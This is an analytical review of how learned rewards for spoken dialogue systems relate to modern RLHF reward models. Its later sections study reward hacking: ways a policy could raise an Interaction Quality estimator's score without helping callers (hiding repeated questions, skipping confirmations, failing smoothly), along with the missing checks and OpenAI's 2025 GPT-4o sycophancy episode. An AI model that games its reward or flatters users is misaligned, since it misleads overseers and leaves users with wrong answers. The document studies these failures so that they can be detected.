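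The objection that comparisons take too much time is reasonable when people make them directly. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors clips one to two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Comparing two phone calls means listening to both, and a caller has experienced only one of them. Chatbots avoid part of this problem because a person can read several possible replies to the same message. The crowd workers in Montreal read four replies and rated each from 1 to 5, while the labellers for Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI read four texts and picked the best one.

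Christiano and colleagues tested how much comparisons helped by instead fitting the reward to each clip's true total score. They minimised the squared error, which is essentially El Asri and colleagues' distance minimisation with a neural network. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot. In the Atari games, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. IQ scores also have a narrow range, so the dialogue estimators may have lost little by predicting them directly. However, a program supplied all the labels, so the test can't show how much comparisons help when human raters are inconsistent.

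### Six systems compared

The table compares five dialogue estimators with the reward model for summaries.

| System | Judges | Judgement | Number | Estimator's inputs | Retrained as the policy learned | Policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Labs appointment line (2012) | callers | score from −1 to 1 per call | 740 | hand-designed stages of the call | no | 3 speaking styles |
| Listening agent (2012) | 2 annotators | rating from 1 to 7 per conversation, converted to rankings | 1,259 conversations | types of utterance | no | 32 types of utterance |
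| Cambridge joint estimator (2016) | callers | success or failure per call | about 150 per policy | 74 numbers per turn, compressed by a network | yes, after each verdict | 20 actions |
| Interaction Quality (2017) | 3 experts | score from 1 to 5 per turn | 14,655 | 16 interaction parameters | no | 16 to 25 actions |
| Montreal chatbot (2017) | crowd workers | rating from 1 to 5 per reply | 199,678 | 1,458 features of the conversation and reply | no | replies from 22 models |
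| OpenAI summaries (2020) | hired labellers | better of two summaries | 64,832 | full text of the post and summary | yes, in batches | any text of up to about 48 tokens |

Neither the number of labels nor the care taken over them distinguishes the older systems from the newer one. The Montreal team collected three times as many ratings as OpenAI collected comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on the best of four texts only about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% among the researchers and 25% by chance. For the next project, the OpenAI group gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on the better of two summaries 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Schmitt and colleagues had written their IQ guidelines for a similar reason.

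### What the dialogue systems had in common with reward models

During reinforcement learning, most of the systems in the table replaced human judgements with a model fitted to those judgements. The two from 2012 are partial exceptions, because their researchers inferred a reward but did not test a policy trained on it. The reasons for using a substitute were also the same. Policies need far more feedback than people can give, and the quality of a conversation or summary is hard to define in a formula.

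The joint estimator that Su and colleagues at Cambridge published in 2016 is the closest match to the method that Christiano and colleagues published a year later. Both groups trained the estimator and the policy together, so that people judged the policy's current behaviour. Both asked for judgements most often at the start, and mainly about cases where the estimator was uncertain. Su and colleagues measured this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, and Christiano and colleagues measured it by the disagreement among several networks. To allow for human error, Su and colleagues included a noise term in their estimator, and Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

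These similarities probably come partly from a common source. Both papers cite 2014 robotics work by Christian Daniel and colleagues, who asked people for feedback where it would be most informative. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing uncertain cases made the results worse in some tasks, which is another reason for caution about Su's claim that doing so improved his policies.

The IQ experiments tested whether a reward estimator could be used to train policies in new domains, which the summarisation work did not. Ultes and colleagues used an estimator trained on bus calls to train new policies for restaurants, hotels and laptops. Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to policies trained on Reddit posts, with no further training on news, and the summaries were nearly as good as those written by people. This shows that the policies transferred well, but it does not show whether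 the reward model would have worked well for training on news. The IQ estimator had an easier task, however, because its inputs did not depend on the subject of the call.

### What was missing

These estimators differ from modern reward models much more in their inputs than in their use of ratings. The 16 interaction parameters contain no information about whether the system gave the right bus time. A reward model for summaries takes both the post and the summary as input, and it starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it can learn to detect claims that the post does not support. It needs human judgements only to learn what people prefer, and for some tasks few are needed. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a policy to continue stories in a more cheerful style. People preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time according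 to their introduction, and 88% according to their results table.

Dialogue researchers also moved towards text. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected satisfaction ratings for 6,800 dialogues. Networks that learned their own representations of the text predicted these ratings better than methods based on hand-chosen features. A recurrent network was best on familiar kinds of dialogue, while BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, generalised better to new kinds. This suggests that pretraining could help where Rojas-Barahona's word-based estimator failed on restaurants, but Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on their predictions.

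The policies differed even more than the estimators. A system with 20 actions can produce 64 million six-turn sequences. Ziegler and colleagues' story policies wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² sequences. Nearly all of these are nonsense, and only the starting model's tendencies, the reward and the drift penalty keep the policy from writing them. The Cambridge system couldn't produce nonsense sentences because it used fixed templates to put each action into words.

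Ultes and colleagues also trained each policy on only 1,000 simulated dialogues, while Ziegler and colleagues used two million pieces of text. More attempts give a policy more chances to find outputs that the estimator scores too highly. So the dialogue experiments tested their estimators only weakly by current standards, even where the policies learned well.

None of the dialogue policies in the table had a drift penalty. The short list of actions partly substituted for one by ruling out strange wording, but a policy could still combine familiar actions in ways that were rare or absent in the rated dialogues. A drift penalty also requires a good starting policy, which the IQ policies lacked because they learned from scratch. Alexa had an established policy in 2022, when Kachuee and colleagues limited how far each update could depart from it. By then, drift penalties were already in use for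 language models.

### Priority and influence

Dialogue researchers used learned rewards long before 2017. Walker's group had turned a formula fitted to satisfaction ratings into a reward by 1998, El Asri and colleagues inferred rewards from callers' scores in 2012, and the Cambridge group trained its joint estimator in 2016. The first policies trained on estimated IQ date from 2017, the same year as Christiano and colleagues' paper, which appeared in June. It is therefore unclear whether the IQ work, the best-known line of research on quality estimators, used them as rewards before that paper appeared, although its rated calls and first estimator date from 2011.

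Researchers outside dialogue can also claim to have anticipated modern reward models. Christiano and colleagues mention TAMER, a 2009 method that learned a reward from a human trainer, and several later projects with robots and simulations. They present their main contribution as getting this existing approach to work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

Judging by the citations, these estimators probably had little influence on modern reward models. Christiano and colleagues cite Sugiyama and colleagues and the 2016 paper by El Asri and colleagues, but only in a list of ten works on learning from ratings or rankings, and they do not cite Ultes or Su. They say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. None of these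 three papers is about dialogue.

Christiano and colleagues also thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, two of El Asri's co-authors in 2016, for reading drafts of their paper. Both had worked on rewards for dialogue systems, but Christiano and colleagues don't say what they contributed.

By 2019 even these citations had disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues cite none of El Asri, Sugiyama, Ultes or Su. They do cite newer research on chatbots, and they took their drift penalty from two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The second of these, from 2019, used the penalty to train dialogue systems on implicit signs of what people preferred. Ziegler and colleagues also mention a 2019 paper on spoken dialogue by Sanghyun Yi and colleagues, which learned rewards from people but used them for a form of supervised learning.

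Stiennon and colleagues cite three works on human feedback in dialogue, probably the papers by Jaques, Yi and a third group that Ziegler and colleagues had discussed. One of the three is also their source for the drift penalty. They trace the reward model itself to research on ranking search results. Dialogue research thus contributed to the training of language models, but its clearest contribution was the drift penalty, which came from work on chatbots that wrote their own text and was missing from the quality estimators.

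The OpenAI papers cite other sources for the main parts of their method, so there is little reason to think those parts came from quality estimators, although ideas can also spread uncited through conversation and shared reading. More likely, two groups of researchers both had too little human feedback and found similar solutions.

### Older features in newer work

Ziegler and colleagues end their paper by naming dialogue as a particularly relevant use for human feedback, because the goal of a dialogue is difficult to define without the person taking part. Dialogue researchers had started to learn rewards for the same reason. In a conversation, unlike a single summary, a reply can be good or bad depending on what happens several turns later, and the user's mood changes along the way. Researchers working on these problems have returned to several features of the older estimators.

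Sun and colleagues hired 40 annotators to rate users' satisfaction on a five-point scale at every turn and at the end of each dialogue. They wanted simulated users whose satisfaction would rise and fall as real users' does. In a preliminary study of online shopping dialogues, they found that when the system failed to understand what users needed, about 64% of users gave more information, 17% asked for a human agent and 10% gave up. A simulator that always repeats its request would not represent the users who asked for a human agent or gave up.

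The annotators rated satisfaction from the dialogue so far, before reading the user's next message, whereas Amazon's annotators had used that message as evidence. Rating without it suits a simulator, which has to predict how the user feels before it can predict what the user will do, but it makes dissatisfaction harder to detect. About 83% of the ratings were a 3, and fewer than 0.2% were a 1, even though Sun and colleagues had selected dialogues that showed signs of negative emotion. An estimator trained on these ratings would have few examples of the failures that a policy most needs to avoid.

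Language models have since taken over the role of the policy. In *RLVER* (2025), the reward is a simulated user's emotion score, which is an absolute score, as in the older dialogue work, rather than a preference between two replies. Feng and colleagues combined simulated emotions with task success in 2025, the kind of blend that Ultes and Maier had recommended four years earlier. The simulated users supply their reactions automatically, whereas the IQ estimator depended on experts' ratings.

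## Whether policies exploited the estimator's cues, and who checked

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a policy learned to exploit an Interaction Quality (IQ) estimator. The simulations had no expert scores to compare with the estimates. But the published tables and transcripts contain some indirect evidence, and other researchers have since shown how to run a direct test.

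### Inputs that a policy can change

A policy can improve most of the 16 inputs to the 2017 support vector machine (SVM) with or without helping the caller.

| Inputs | Change that helps the caller | Change that may only raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions (2) | understand the answer the first time | ask something else before returning to the question, or act on a guess |
| Questions or statements (2) | ask only what is needed | make an offer before asking about everything that matters |
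| Confirmation (1) | confirm doubtful items | confirm always or never, whichever the estimator rates higher |
| Number of exchanges (1) | find the right answer sooner | finish sooner with a wrong answer |
| Recogniser's results (10) | word questions clearly | add easy yes-or-no questions |

Ultes and colleagues do not report how much weight the estimator gave each input, so the last column lists possibilities. The evidence is strongest for dialogue length, since the average estimated IQ (AIQ) fell steadily as simulated dialogues got longer.

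The repetition inputs compare each question only with the one in the previous turn, so asking for the price, then the area, then the price again does not count as a repetition. They also cover only the last three exchanges, and the reward uses only the score at the final turn. A system could therefore ask the same question four times at the start of a call, and the repetition inputs would be back to zero by the end, though the extra turns would still lower the reward. The 2019 neural network (a BiLSTM) received the repetition input for every exchange, which covered early repetitions but still missed a question repeated after a different one.

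Easy questions could raise the score in a similar way. Suppose the recogniser has rejected two of the first five inputs. Three more questions that callers can answer with a clear "yes" raise the share of successful recognitions from 60% to 75% and leave the last three exchanges free of recognition errors. The three extra turns subtract three points from the reward, while a one-point rise in estimated IQ adds five. Simulation can't reveal this effect if the error model corrupts the same share of answers to every question, even though some questions are easier to answer clearly than others on a real telephone line.

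### Rewards for smooth failures

The estimator can't detect whether the caller got the right information, so the IQ reward can be higher for a failed dialogue than for a successful one. The estimated scores in this example are invented.

| Six-turn dialogue | Success reward (R_TS) | IQ reward (R_IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails but sounds smooth, estimated IQ 4 | −6 | 9 |
| Succeeds after several misunderstandings, estimated IQ 2 | 14 | −1 |

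Although a policy can't choose to fail smoothly, it does control whether the system checks for mistakes. Suppose the system mishears the type of food in 20% of calls and the caller doesn't notice. Without a confirmation, the call takes five turns and ends with an IQ score of 4, whether or not the restaurant is right. A confirmation adds a turn, and if it reveals a mistake, correcting it takes another turn and lowers the final score to 3.

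Under R_IQ, the expected reward is 10 points for skipping the confirmation and 7.8 for asking. Under R_TS, it is 11 for skipping and 13.8 for asking, so the two rewards favour opposite choices. This disagreement depends on the caller missing the mistake, because a caller who objects to the wrong restaurant makes the call longer and clumsier, which the estimator can detect. A simulated caller has its goal in memory and may object more reliably than a person would, so the problem could be worse on real calls than in simulation.

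### Where success fell and the score rose

In the 2017 simulations, the IQ reward significantly lowered success in four of the 18 combinations of domain and error rate. In three of those four, AIQ rose significantly.

| Domain | Error rate | Success, R_TS → R_IQ | AIQ, R_TS → R_IQ | Turns, R_TS → R_IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 30% | 84% → 76% | 3.34 → 3.46 (not significant) | 5.7 → 5.5 |
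| Cambridge hotels | 15% | 79% → 66% | 2.69 → 3.21 | 7.3 → 6.5 |
| TV | 0% | 92% → 86% | 3.08 → 3.42 | 5.8 → 5.8 |
| TV | 15% | 85% → 78% | 2.85 → 3.44 | 6.8 → 5.9 |

For Cambridge hotels, the averages imply that the IQ-trained policies earned 3.3 more points than the success-trained ones under R_IQ and 1.9 fewer under R_TS, which is the pattern that exploiting the estimator's cues would produce.

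Chance alone is a poor explanation for all four drops. If the rewards were equally good and the tests independent, 18 tests at the 5% level would produce four or more significant drops only about one time in 1,000. However, each success rate is an average over only three trained policies. If one of the three trains badly and succeeds 20 percentage points less often, the average falls by almost seven points, which is about the size of the drop in the TV domain. Some of the drops may therefore reflect bad training runs.

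Ultes's 2019 simulations repeated part of the earlier experiments, leaving out the TV domain. For Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate, SVM-trained policies again had lower success, but their AIQ did not rise, so poor learning is a more likely cause than exploitation. For Cambridge restaurants at a 30% error rate, the gap in success shrank to two points and was no longer significant.

Lower success and higher AIQ also appeared together elsewhere. When the BiLSTM supplied the reward for San Francisco restaurants at a 15% error rate, success fell from 90% to 84% and AIQ rose from 2.85 to 3.01, and both changes were significant. The only other cases were one-point drops in success for Cambridge restaurants without noise. If policies had learned to exploit the estimator reliably in a particular domain, the pattern should have recurred in that domain.

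A trade-off between dialogue length and task success could also explain these results. Experts lower their scores when a call runs too long, so they might prefer the IQ-trained policies' shorter dialogues even if more of those dialogues fail. The policies would then have raised IQ as experts rate it, and the problem would be using IQ as the only goal. Success rates can't distinguish this from exploitation.

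### Higher scores without shorter dialogues

The noise-free simulations give a better indication of whether the policies exploited the estimator's cues. In three of the six domains, AIQ rose significantly although the dialogues were hardly shorter, or were slightly longer.

| Domain, without noise | Success, R_TS → R_IQ | AIQ, R_TS → R_IQ | Turns, R_TS → R_IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge hotels | 97% → 96% | 3.02 → 3.32 | 5.74 → 5.79 |
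| San Francisco hotels | 94% → 93% | 3.10 → 3.36 | 5.66 → 5.92 |
| TV | 92% → 86% | 3.08 → 3.42 | 5.84 → 5.76 |

Length can't explain these gains. The recogniser's results probably can't either, because the simulator did not corrupt any of the caller's inputs. So the policies had probably learned to change the five remaining inputs, which describe the system's own behaviour, such as how many questions it asked and repeated in the last three exchanges.

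This may have been a real improvement for the two hotel systems, since success barely changed and callers presumably dislike repeated questions. The TV result is more suspicious because success fell by six points. Ultes and colleagues do not report counts of repeated questions, confirmations and early offers in the test dialogues, which would have shown what the policies had changed.

### The two printed dialogues

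They come closest to analyzing the cues when they remark that training on IQ reduced the number of repetitions. They suggest this may be linked to the input for repeated questions, and print the two restaurant calls described at the start as examples. The call for European food (estimated IQ 1) came from a success-trained policy, and the call for international food (estimated IQ 4) came from an IQ-trained one.

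At the final turn, the estimator's inputs about the system's behaviour were almost the same for both calls. Each call ended with an offer and had two questions in its last three exchanges. The European call differed only in that one of those questions was a repetition and the call was one exchange longer. Its repeated greeting and its first repetition of the price question came before the last three exchanges, so they were not counted. Either the estimator penalised these small differences heavily, or much of the three-point gap came from the recogniser's results, which the paper does not print.

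The call for international food also includes a repetition that the estimator could not detect. The system asks the caller to confirm "international", asks for the price range, and then asks for the same confirmation again. This one dialogue is weak evidence that the policy had learned to separate repeated questions to avoid detection, and two details count against that explanation. An immediate repetition would have come in the third of six exchanges, too early to affect the repetition inputs at the end. The system also had a reason to ask again, since the caller had answered the first confirmation with "international" instead of yes or no. A fair test would count separated repetitions in many dialogues from both kinds of policy.

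### Policies scored by their own reward

The AIQ values in the first study by Ultes and colleagues and in the later simulations came from the same estimator that supplied the reward. They are weak evidence of better dialogues because training favours any behaviour the estimator overrates.

Suppose experts would rate two ways of handling a call at 3 each on average, but the estimator rates them 3.4 and 2.9. Training on the estimator favours the first. If the same estimator is then used to evaluate the policy, AIQ rises by half a point, although experts would see no improvement. Testing on more dialogues doesn't help, because the estimator makes the same error on all of them.

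In 2019, Ultes could have checked the policies trained with each of his two estimators by scoring them with the other, but he reported no such scores. He did score the success-trained policies with both estimators, which shows how much the two disagreed about the same dialogues.

| Error rate | SVM's score for success-trained policies | BiLSTM's score for the same policies | SVM's gain from training on its score | BiLSTM's gain from training on its score |
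|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.23 | 3.31 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 15% | 2.76 | 3.02 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 2.49 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The gap between the two estimators grew from 0.08 points without noise to 0.29 at the highest error rate. This 0.21-point increase is larger than the BiLSTM's entire gain from training. The SVM's scores fell more than the BiLSTM's as noise increased, so at least one estimator was inaccurate about the effect of noise. A constant gap would not matter, since it would leave the order of the dialogues unchanged.

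If the SVM-trained policies had also scored higher with the BiLSTM, their gain would probably not have been due to quirks of the SVM. If the gain had disappeared, that would have been good evidence of exploitation. The test would still have missed errors that both estimators share, such as overlooking wrong answers.

### Checks made and missing

Researchers did compare policies on measures other than the estimator's score.

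| Check | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task success in simulation | Ultes and colleagues; Ultes; Rojas-Barahona | mostly similar without noise in the feature-based experiments; lower in some noisy settings |
| Satisfaction ratings from callers | Ultes and colleagues, for Cambridge restaurants | slightly higher than with the success reward |
| Ratings from Alexa customers | Serban and colleagues, for a different estimator | no better than a simple rule for policies trained on the reward model |
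| Expert scores for the trained policies' dialogues | none found | |
| Training without a suspected cue | none found | |
| Scoring one estimator's policy with the other | not reported in the 2019 results | |

The checks rule out the worst outcomes in the systems they covered. A policy that had learned mainly to raise the estimator's score would probably have failed far more often, but success did not fall significantly in 14 of the 18 combinations from 2017. Callers' ratings did not fall either. The policies also had few opportunities to learn to exploit the estimator, with at most 25 actions and 1,000 training dialogues. Some ways of raising the score, such as repeating fewer questions, probably make calls better.

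This defence is limited because the callers rated only the Cambridge restaurant system, while the suspicious results came mainly from the hotel and TV domains. The Cambridge group also found in 2011 that callers often overlook failures, so their ratings could show that a policy annoyed them, but not that it politely recommended the wrong restaurant.

Rojas-Barahona reports none of the three missing checks for her word-based reward, and none appears in the abstract of the 2021 journal article by Ultes and Maier.

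Collecting expert scores would have taken little work. The reward depends on the last turn, so three experts rating only the last turn of 100 dialogues would have made 300 judgements, compared with 14,655 for the estimator's training data. Recordings of the live calls would have been the obvious choice to rate. The raters should have known each caller's task, so that they could notice calls that went smoothly but failed the task.

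Researchers could have tested the repetition cue without raters by removing its two inputs, retraining the estimator, and training new policies on it. If the new policies repeated more questions but succeeded more often, the inputs had probably discouraged useful repetitions. If they repeated more without succeeding more often, the inputs had probably helped.

### A reward checked against new users

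Dialogue researchers had already published a more direct check of a learned reward. Rieser and Lemon remarked in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011) that the quality of reward functions had received little attention despite their central role. They had trained a policy for a talking music player, and its reward was a PARADISE formula that predicted how easy users found the task. The formula came from dialogues in which a hidden human played the system.

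Seventeen people then typed 204 dialogues with two versions of the player while doing a driving simulation. One version used the trained policy and the other imitated the hidden humans. The trained policy earned much more reward. Users also gave it better ratings, which were not computed from the reward formula, for ease (5.51 against 4.78) and on all four other questions.

Rieser and Lemon also refitted the formula twice, using the new users' ratings. Each turn lowered the predicted ease by 0.20 points in the original formula and by 0.36 in the one fitted to the trained policy's dialogues. The original matched the new formulas poorly (R² = 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match), while the two new ones were almost identical (R² = 0.98). All three favoured shorter dialogues and better presentation of the results, so the original was correct about the direction of these effects, but its weights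 were wrong.

The researchers concluded that the original formula was a valid first estimate. Their table of prediction errors doesn't fully test this, because it leaves out how well the original formula predicted ratings for the trained policy. Users also completed almost every task, so the study can't show whether the reward would have favoured dialogues that went smoothly but failed the task. Still, unlike the IQ experiments, the study collected new ratings for a trained policy and used them to examine the reward itself.

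### Changing the reply and keeping the rest

An estimator can also be tested before anyone trains a policy on it. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, which Sun and colleagues had labelled for satisfaction. It had the language model GPT-4 rewrite only the last system reply, so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. Two people checked each rewritten dialogue, with a third to settle disagreements, and *CAUSE* kept only those where the label had changed.

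They tested BERT and ASAP, two estimators trained on labelled dialogues. ASAP models how satisfaction changes from turn to turn. They also tested two open language models, Zephyr and Mistral, which received only a few examples. The counts below are for one of the two collections and can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Estimator | Bad replies detected, original dialogues | Bad replies detected, rewritten dialogues | Good original replies wrongly marked bad |
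|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 of 40 | 0 of 524 | 0 of 811 |
| ASAP | 19 of 40 | 14 of 524 | 22 of 811 |
| Zephyr | 15 of 40 | 465 of 524 | 198 of 811 |
| Mistral | 12 of 40 | 429 of 524 | 141 of 811 |

BERT was 95% accurate on the original dialogues because it classified every reply as satisfactory, but its accuracy fell to 3.5% on the rewritten ones. As a reward, it would have given the policy nothing to learn from. ASAP detected almost half of the original bad replies but hardly any of the rewritten ones. It seems to have relied mostly on the earlier turns, which the rewriting left unchanged. A policy trained on its score could give a useless answer at the end of a pleasant conversation and lose little reward.

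Abolghasemi and colleagues blame the training data, which contained few bad replies. Giving BERT and ASAP more copies of the bad examples helped only a little. The language models did much better on the rewritten dialogues, but they missed most of the original bad replies. The bad replies GPT-4 wrote were probably more obvious than real ones, so the test shows whether an estimator notices blatant failures. If so, ASAP's result is worse than it first appears, and the language models' result is less impressive.

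The IQ estimators that use recogniser inputs would certainly fail such a test if the rewritten reply differed only in giving a wrong bus time, because their inputs would not change.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Testing the estimator can reveal a weakness, but not whether a policy will exploit it. To find that out, researchers have to train the policy for longer and longer while tracking an independent measure. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward-model overoptimisation.

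The equivalent for dialogue would be to train policies on the SVM and score them with the BiLSTM, or preferably with experts, at several stages of training. The IQ simulations tested each policy once, after 1,000 dialogues. If real quality peaks and then falls during training, a single test can't show whether the policy had passed the peak.

One possible remedy is to retrain the estimator along with the policy. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) describes a system that alternates between training the two, so a reward that has become misleading can change. However, the system infers its reward from recorded dialogues rather than from satisfaction ratings, so its target differs from IQ.

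OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale in 2025. On 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

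Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

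*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations before the release did not detect the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because it got good ratings in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Those ratings measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing its faults. AIQ has this weakness more severely, since the same estimator supplies both the reward and the result.

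The GPT-4o case may not strictly count as exploitation, because users may have liked the replies that earned a thumbs-up. In that case, approval in the moment was a poor goal even if the reward measured it correctly. A restaurant guide trained to satisfy callers has the same problem, because callers can be pleased with a wrong answer until they arrive at the restaurant.
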